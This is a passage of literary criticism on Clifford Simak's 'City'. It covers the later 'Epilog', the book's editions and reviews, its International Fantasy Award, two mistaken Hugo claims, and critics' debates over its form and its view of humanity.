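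The Dogs have now lost a world by keeping the rule against killing. In "Paradise", Tyler Webster would not murder one man, Fowler, to keep the human race on Earth, and Sýkora concludes that in Simak's work moral duty always overrides a calculation of consequences. Simak extends the rule to the ants, though they are a harder test than Fowler. He was an innocent man with good news, whereas the ants enslave robots, can't be reasoned with and will eventually leave no room for anyone else.

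But the Dogs never get to apply it. Sýkora writes that they leave because they do not want to break their highest law, and perhaps they would have refused the poison if they had heard of it. Jenkins makes sure they don't. He could safely tell Homer the truth if he were certain the Dogs would refuse, but he has some reason for doubt, because a few of the animals have started dreaming of fresh kills. The peace therefore depends partly on what Jenkins keeps from the Dogs, and he is still deciding for others without asking them, as he did when he sent Jerome's ship away.

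### "Epilog"

Silverberg suggests that Simak may have come to find this ending too bleak and inconclusive. After Campbell died in 1971, the writer and editor Harry Harrison put together *Astounding* (1973), a memorial anthology of new stories by Campbell's regular authors, and Simak wrote a second ending, "Epilog," for it. Sýkora reports that Simak was reluctant to add to *City* because he felt that the eight tales were complete. According to Vredenburgh, he decided that a ninth would be appropriate because all but one of the eight had appeared in Campbell's magazine. "Epilog" was an odd tribute in one respect, because it continues the story of the ants, the one tale Campbell had turned down.

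Thousands of years after the Dogs left, Jenkins is still looking after Webster House, with some mice for company. The ants' building covers the rest of the Earth, but for some reason they have left the land around the house alone. (Summaries disagree about how much. Ewald says five acres in Simak Bibliography's *Epilog*, Vredenburgh says a circle five miles across, and Johnny Pez says a circle of ten miles.) One day Jenkins notices a crack in the building and goes in. The ants have died out, and only huge anthills remain inside, each with a sculpture of a kicking foot on top.

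The foot must be Joe's. He had given the ants warmth, food and their first carts, but to judge by the sculptures, they remembered him for the kick. Simak doesn't say whether they worshipped the foot, feared it or were only recording what had happened. Dogs and ants both owe their start to a human being, whom they reimagined after he was gone. The Dogs tell affectionate stories about Man without proof that he existed, while the ants, who had met only one man, made a monument of the worst thing he did to them.

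Then a starship lands, and Andrew, the old wild robot, steps out. The robots have found life on other worlds, and Andrew tells Jenkins that "there is work to do". Jenkins realizes that even his own memories of people are fading. He agrees to go, regretting only that a robot cannot weep for the place.

"The Simple Way" settles what happens to the Dogs and their law, but leaves the ants in possession of the Earth and Jenkins with nobody to serve. In "Epilog", the ants have died out and Jenkins gets a job. This changes how the earlier decision looks, because in the 1952 ending the Dogs surrender the planet to a species that seems bound to keep it. Jon Webster might say that poison would have saved the Dogs' world and only hastened the ants' extinction, and Jenkins might reply that the ants are gone and nobody had to kill them. Simak does not side with either. Kelly singles out an idea from late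 in the book, that the ants succeeded because they were stable in their environment and people were not. "Epilog" undoes that contrast, because the ants die out despite their stability.

A reader commenting on Vredenburgh's essay finds "The Simple Way" rather disappointing and wants "Epilog" in its rightful place as the crowning story. "Epilog" gives the book a firmer ending, but it has no scholar's note. Sýkora explains that it is not a fragment of the legend, and it could hardly be one, since no Dog was there and the only witness left by starship. The commenter on Brown's article who missed hearing from the Webster women also regrets that the dog editors do not introduce "Epilog" as a newly found folktale. A copy with eight tales ends with events that the Dogs' scholars doubt, whereas in "Epilog" Simak tells the reader what became of the Earth and no Dog disputes it.

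### Which editions have it

For eight years, "Epilog" was available only outside *City*. The better-supported date for the expanded book is 1981, which both the Gnome Press bibliography and SF Encyclopedia give. Author Wars describes an Ace paperback printing of October 1981 with a real "Author's Note" by Simak on the story's history. Coats gives 1980, as does a passage that Simak Bibliography reproduces. An earlier Ace printing with "Epilog" is conceivable, since Author Wars counts the October 1981 printing as at least Ace's seventh, but neither source for 1980 identifies one.

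The 2003 Science Fiction Book Club edition followed the original text and left out "Epilog", but the Old Earth Books hardcover included it a year later. According to Author Wars, Collier, Methuen and Mandarin also published editions with the story, as did Open Road in a 2015 ebook. In 2023 Open Road made "Epilog" the title story of a separate collection, and it credits Wixon with an introduction to each story.

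Author Wars' *Notes on Epilog (City)* lists a piece by that name in the Old Earth edition. Its title follows the pattern of the Dogs' notes, but it is very probably Simak writing as himself rather than the scholar's note that is missing from "Epilog". The catalogue classes it as an essay, whereas Author Wars' *Notes on the First Tale* classes the Dogs' commentary as short fiction. This reading also matches what Brown's reader found in a modern edition. Simak had already introduced the story in the 1973 anthology, as Author Wars' *Introduction (Epilog)* records. The later notes may reprint that introduction under new titles, though the catalogue does not link them.

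## Reviews, the International Fantasy Award and later judgement

Most reviewers in 1952 were delighted with the book, which then contained only the eight tales and their notes; "Epilog" came twenty-one years later. Basil Davenport reviewed it in *The New York Times Book Review* on 14 September, more than three months after publication. The Gnome Press bibliography quotes him as saying that each story is satisfying and that together they have "a good deal more depth than most science fiction". August Derleth, a Wisconsin novelist who also published fantasy and horror, wrote in Madison's *Capital Times* on 2 October that *City* ought to rank among the decade's best science fiction.

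Magazine reviewers agreed. In the October *Galaxy*, Groff Conklin called the book "completely enthralling". In that month's *Magazine of Fantasy and Science Fiction*, the editors, Anthony Boucher and J. Francis McComas, called *City* "a high-water mark in science fiction writing" and admitted that they had given up objectivity for "a loud, partisan 'Whee!'" Miller's January review was cooler about the dog scholars' notes but still favourable. Damon Knight, a critic known for his harsh reviews of bad science fiction, ended his review with the words "Burn the jacket." Judging by what he wrote about the book later, he thought well of the book itself.

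### The prize and two mistaken Hugos

Several of these reviewers also judged the International Fantasy Award, which *City* won in 1953. Four British enthusiasts, including the novelist John Wyndham, had started it two years earlier for the best fantasy or science fiction book of the year. According to SF Encyclopedia's *International Fantasy Award*, the founders picked the first winner themselves, and an international panel took over in 1952. The trophy was a rocket with a cigarette lighter attached to its base.

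The American judges included Davenport, Derleth, Miller, and Boucher and McComas, who shared a ballot. The Encyclopedia gives a single list of judges for all the award's years, so they may not all have voted in 1953. If they did, four of the ballots came from people who had already praised *City* in print, and the prize adds less to the evidence of the reviews than it seems to. The field was small, and anyone qualified to judge science fiction books was probably reviewing them too.

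The Science Fiction Awards Database's *International Fantasy Awards All Nominees* lists the two books that *City* beat. C. M. Kornbluth's *Takeoff* is about building a Moon rocket. *Player Piano*, Kurt Vonnegut's first novel, is set in an America where machines have taken most people's work. Its subject is similar to that of Simak's first tale, in which hydroponics has put farmers out of work.

Silverberg calls the award the most significant in the field at that time. It had little competition, since the World Science Fiction Convention gave its first Hugo Awards in September 1953, gave none in 1954, and made them yearly only from 1955. The International Fantasy Award was last given in 1957, to *The Lord of the Rings*.

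*City* never won a Hugo, although Ace said it had in its 1973 paperback printing. Kelly explains in Black Gate that Ace had confused the Hugo with the International Fantasy Award. The mistake was easy to make, since Simak had by then won Hugos for "The Big Front Yard" and *Way Station*.

The other, more recent mistake concerns the Retro Hugos, which honour work from years when nobody awarded the prize. In 2020 the convention, held online from New Zealand, gave one to "City", the novelette of May 1944. Sýkora writes that this confirmed the excellence of the book, but his own note cites the 1945 Retro Hugos, which covered work published in 1944, and the book did not exist until 1952. The story's win is itself odd, because *Astounding*'s readers had ranked it fourth in its issue, and seventy-six years later the voters named it the best novelette of its year. Unlike the readers of 1944, the voters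 knew what the story had led to.

### Lists, reprints and foreign titles

Derleth's forecast proved right. In April 1960, Knight chose *City* as one of the ten best science fiction books of the 1950s. The Science Fiction Writers of America later voted on the best short stories published before they set up their own awards, and the resulting anthology, *The Science Fiction Hall of Fame* (1970), includes "Huddling Place". Ace had published the whole book in paperback in 1958, and the British publisher Gollancz has since reprinted it in its SF Masterworks series of classics.

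Simak's reputation has not kept up with his book's. Sýkora quotes the critic Christopher Cokinos, who wrote in 2014 that Simak had become "a kind of footnote" to the Golden Age of science fiction, roughly the first dozen years of Campbell's editorship. Ewald says American critics virtually ignored Simak and classified him as a writer of Midwestern pastoral.

SF Encyclopedia, in an entry updated in November 2025, calls *City* Simak's best-known book but judges *Way Station* (1963) probably his best novel, praising its warmth and imaginative detail. The hero of *Way Station* is a lonely Wisconsin farmer who receives immortality in return for running a stopping place for alien travellers. The preference is reasonable if the two books are compared as novels, because *Way Station* has one hero and one house, and Simak did not assemble it from old magazine stories.

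The same entry's complaint that Jenkins acts like Stepin Fetchit in the early tales gets some support from "Masquerade", a story Simak published in *Astounding* in 1941, three years before he invented Jenkins. According to a reader who has translated Simak into Spanish, commenting on Science Fiction Ruminations' *Exploration Log 5* (2024), the story contains a stereotyped Black character called Rastus. A 1954 reprint leaves Rastus out, and the commenter can't tell whether Simak or his editor made the cut, or whether the aim was only to save pages. In *City*, however, Simak doesn't present the Websters' household as innocent. Kelly quotes a line from "Huddling Place" that describes country life as having "robots in place of serfs", and in that tale mankind loses the Juwain philosophy because of the butler's deference.

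The book has also had success in France, where it came out in 1952 as *Demain les chiens* ("Tomorrow the Dogs"). Sýkora lists the German edition of 1964, *Als es noch Menschen gab* ("When There Were Still People"), the Czech edition of 1970, which has nearly the same title, and the Italian edition of 1976, whose title means "Endless Years". None of the four titles mentions a city. The German and Czech titles refer to humanity from a time after its end, as the dog scholars do, so a reader gets the point of the frame from the cover.

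The novelist Michel Houellebecq called *City* a masterpiece in an interview with The Paris Review (2010). He had already singled it out in an essay dated to 2006 by *Houellebecq and Science* (2011), a post on the blog Eastbound Reframing. According to the blog, Houellebecq dismisses nearly all twentieth-century literature and thought except science fiction. He finds it less elegant than the fantastic tales of Wells and Stevenson, but thinks that after Hiroshima it offered the most important ideas about the human condition. Even so, *Clifford Simak et Pierre Boulle*, a French essay by Pièces et main d'œuvre, introduces Simak as a writer nobody ever mentioned at school.

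### One book or eight

Gnome described *City* as a novel on the jacket, but critics have never quite agreed on whether it is one. In *Galaxy* in October 1965, Algis Budrys called it the best example of a pasteup, or fix-up, "that had been begging to be done". He evidently felt that the stories already belonged together. Kelly finds the book beautiful but calls it a "kitchen-sink fix-up novel".

Silverberg sides with Budrys, saying that the robots, the immortality, the exploration of space and the parallel worlds all follow "in unforced sequence" from the idea that people leave the cities. This is hard to accept, because nothing about cheap land and family planes leads to telepathic animals on Jupiter, and Simak wrote "Desertion" before he had invented the Websters.

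Silverberg is more convincing when he says the book is about the loss of community. Simak keeps returning to what holds creatures together once they can manage alone, from Gramp's vanished neighbours to the Dogs' brotherhood of animals. The plot is a pile of separate ideas, as Kelly complains, but the subject stays much the same.

Readers continue to single out individual stories, which would be unusual for chapters of an ordinary novel. The Science Fiction Writers of America chose "Huddling Place", the Retro Hugo voters chose "City", and Silverberg and Kelly both pick out "Desertion". The judges of the International Fantasy Award don't seem to have minded that the book could be divided this way. They gave the prize to a collection of John Collier's short stories the year before *City* and to another fix-up, Theodore Sturgeon's *More Than Human*, the year after. Davenport's view that the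 stories are good singly and deeper together still describes the book better than either "novel" or "collection".

### The farmers or the lopers

A critic's view of what *City* is about depends a good deal on which tale he starts from. Joachim Boaz, who runs Science Fiction Ruminations, starts from the first. In a September 2024 article in the fanzine *Journey Planet* on organized labour in Simak's fiction of the 1940s and 1950s, he argues that Simak was in touch with the radical politics of the Midwest, above all with Minnesota's Farmer-Labor Party, which tried to unite city workers and farmers. The article mentions *City* only in passing, but Boaz thinks it fits the argument. His review of the 1944 story shows why, as he admires its sympathy for the dispossessed farmers.

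Boaz's reading brings out the importance of the squatters, who are easy to overlook beside Gramp and his lawnmower. It also makes sense of where the mutants live in "Census". They live among the descendants of those farmers, so Joe, who later hands out the means of emptying the Earth, lives among the people the new economy discarded. The ending of "City" fits Boaz's reading less well. The farmers take up arms, but a rich man's cheque saves them, and they get a place in a museum. A writer with strong anti-capitalist views could have given them a better bargain, or at least put more emphasis on how poor this one is.

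Sýkora starts from "Desertion" and thinks it should have given the book its title. He argues against readings like that of the film scholar Vivian Sobchack, who described *City* in 1988 as stories "unified by their location in a city". She was wrong, since most of the tales take place in the country or on Jupiter. The book would not have lasted long as a forecast of urban decline anyway, since the number of city dwellers rose from 746 million in 1950 to 3.42 billion in 2009, by Sýkora's figures. Adventures Fantastic's *Retro Hugos City by Clifford D. Simak* gives Simak some credit for writing before the postwar move to the suburbs, though that move had already begun. But suburbs depend on a nearby city, which Simak's people no longer need.

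Sýkora treats the flight from the cities as background to the book's real subject, which is what people would do if they could enter paradise at once by giving up their human bodies. In his reading, Simak's answer is that nearly all of them would go. Sýkora compares Fowler's experience as a loper with a 2008 essay by the philosopher Nick Bostrom on why a person might want to become posthuman, meaning a being whose health, mind and feelings far exceed what humans can reach. Like Fowler, Bostrom's imagined posthuman finds joys and thoughts that no human could have had. Sýkora concludes that nobody who had crossed over would want to come back.

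He goes further and calls the move to Jupiter a hedonistic suicide, relying on the biochemist Ladislav Kováč, who predicts that humans will die out because they are built to seek pleasure. He argues that the more pleasure they get, the more they need, and that they will eventually prefer virtual worlds to real life and put their energy into pleasure instead of children. Kováč contradicts the philosopher Robert Nozick, who argued in 1974 that most of us would refuse to plug into a machine that could give us any experience we liked, because we want to do things and be in touch with reality, not just feel as if we are.

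But Jupiter is not such a machine, because the lopers are on a real planet and Fowler and Towser are excited above all by how much they begin to understand. Fowler also gives up paradise to tell other people about it, which a pleasure-seeker would be unlikely to do. Simak did write about the sort of people Kováč has in mind, but they are the ones who stayed behind in the dream tanks of Geneva.

"Voluntary" is also too broad, since it doesn't cover the people sealed up in Geneva or the websters Jenkins took away. SF Encyclopedia describes the people on Jupiter as escaping the limits of the human body and finding transcendence, so not everyone agrees that they have come to an end.

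Sýkora is right that "Desertion" and "Paradise" contain the book's most important event, and the order in which Simak wrote the stories supports this. His case against the title is weaker, because the last human society on Earth is a sealed city and the ants eventually cover the planet with a building. *City* is also a good joke as the title of a book supposedly edited by Dogs, since "What is a city?" is one of the questions the pups ask in the preface and no Dog can answer it.

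### How much Simak liked people

Silverberg, who knew Simak, considers *City* "basically an excursion into misanthropy", written by a kind man who had lost patience with his own species. He thinks it is a bad mistake to read Simak's work as gentle because the stories are full of farms, dogs and fishing, or because everybody who met Simak seems to have liked him. He compares Simak with Robert Frost, whose poems about mended fences and hired men passed for cheerful country verse until readers noticed how bleak they were.

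Boaz, who has read many interviews with Simak, also warns against taking the pastoral at face value. Simak knew that nostalgia had shaped the countryside in his stories, and admitted that he found his childhood home a much harder place when he went back.

In a passage reprinted by Simak Bibliography, Ewald says that a lighter touch saves the book from being "doomsday" literature and that everything turns out right in the end. The dog scholars do provide plenty of comedy, but the happy ending Ewald describes depends on the websters' fresh start, which fails. D. Cloyce Smith, an Amazon reviewer quoted on the same page, is closer to the mood of the book. He points out that it contains no real apocalypse, only isolation and loneliness, and suspects that this may be the most depressing future of all.

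In 2016 two scholars took up the question and reached nearly opposite answers. Both were interested in how the story is told from a time after human beings. Juliette Feyel's *Présent rétrospectif et détour post-humain chez Clifford Simak et Michel Houellebecq* compares *City* with Houellebecq's *The Possibility of an Island* (2005). In both novels, a narrator living after humanity's extinction describes our own period. Feyel concludes that Simak appears to be the more antihumanist of the two. The choice of narrators may help explain why, since Houellebecq's future narrators are clones of humans, while Simak's are dogs, most of whose experts think humans never existed.

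In *After Humanity* (2016), Gerry Canavan discusses *City* alongside Wells's *The Time Machine* and Vonnegut's *Galápagos* (1985), in which people evolve into small-brained creatures rather like sea lions. Canavan asks whether humane values can survive the certainty that our species will end. He finds that Vonnegut and Simak both appear to be pessimists with little regard for humanity, but that each book has a "submerged" humanism that contradicts this appearance.

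Canavan's reading fits *City* better. Simak judges people harshly, but by a rule against killing that they had adopted themselves, and that Tyler Webster kept even though it meant losing the human race. The Dogs' project, peace among all creatures, is an old human hope. Sýkora, too, says that the Dogs carry on ideals that people never managed to live up to. If Simak had given up on those ideals, he would not have needed to give them to the Dogs. The best evidence for Feyel's reading is in the eighth tale, where the last human being to speak in the 1952 book recommends poison and goes back to sleep.
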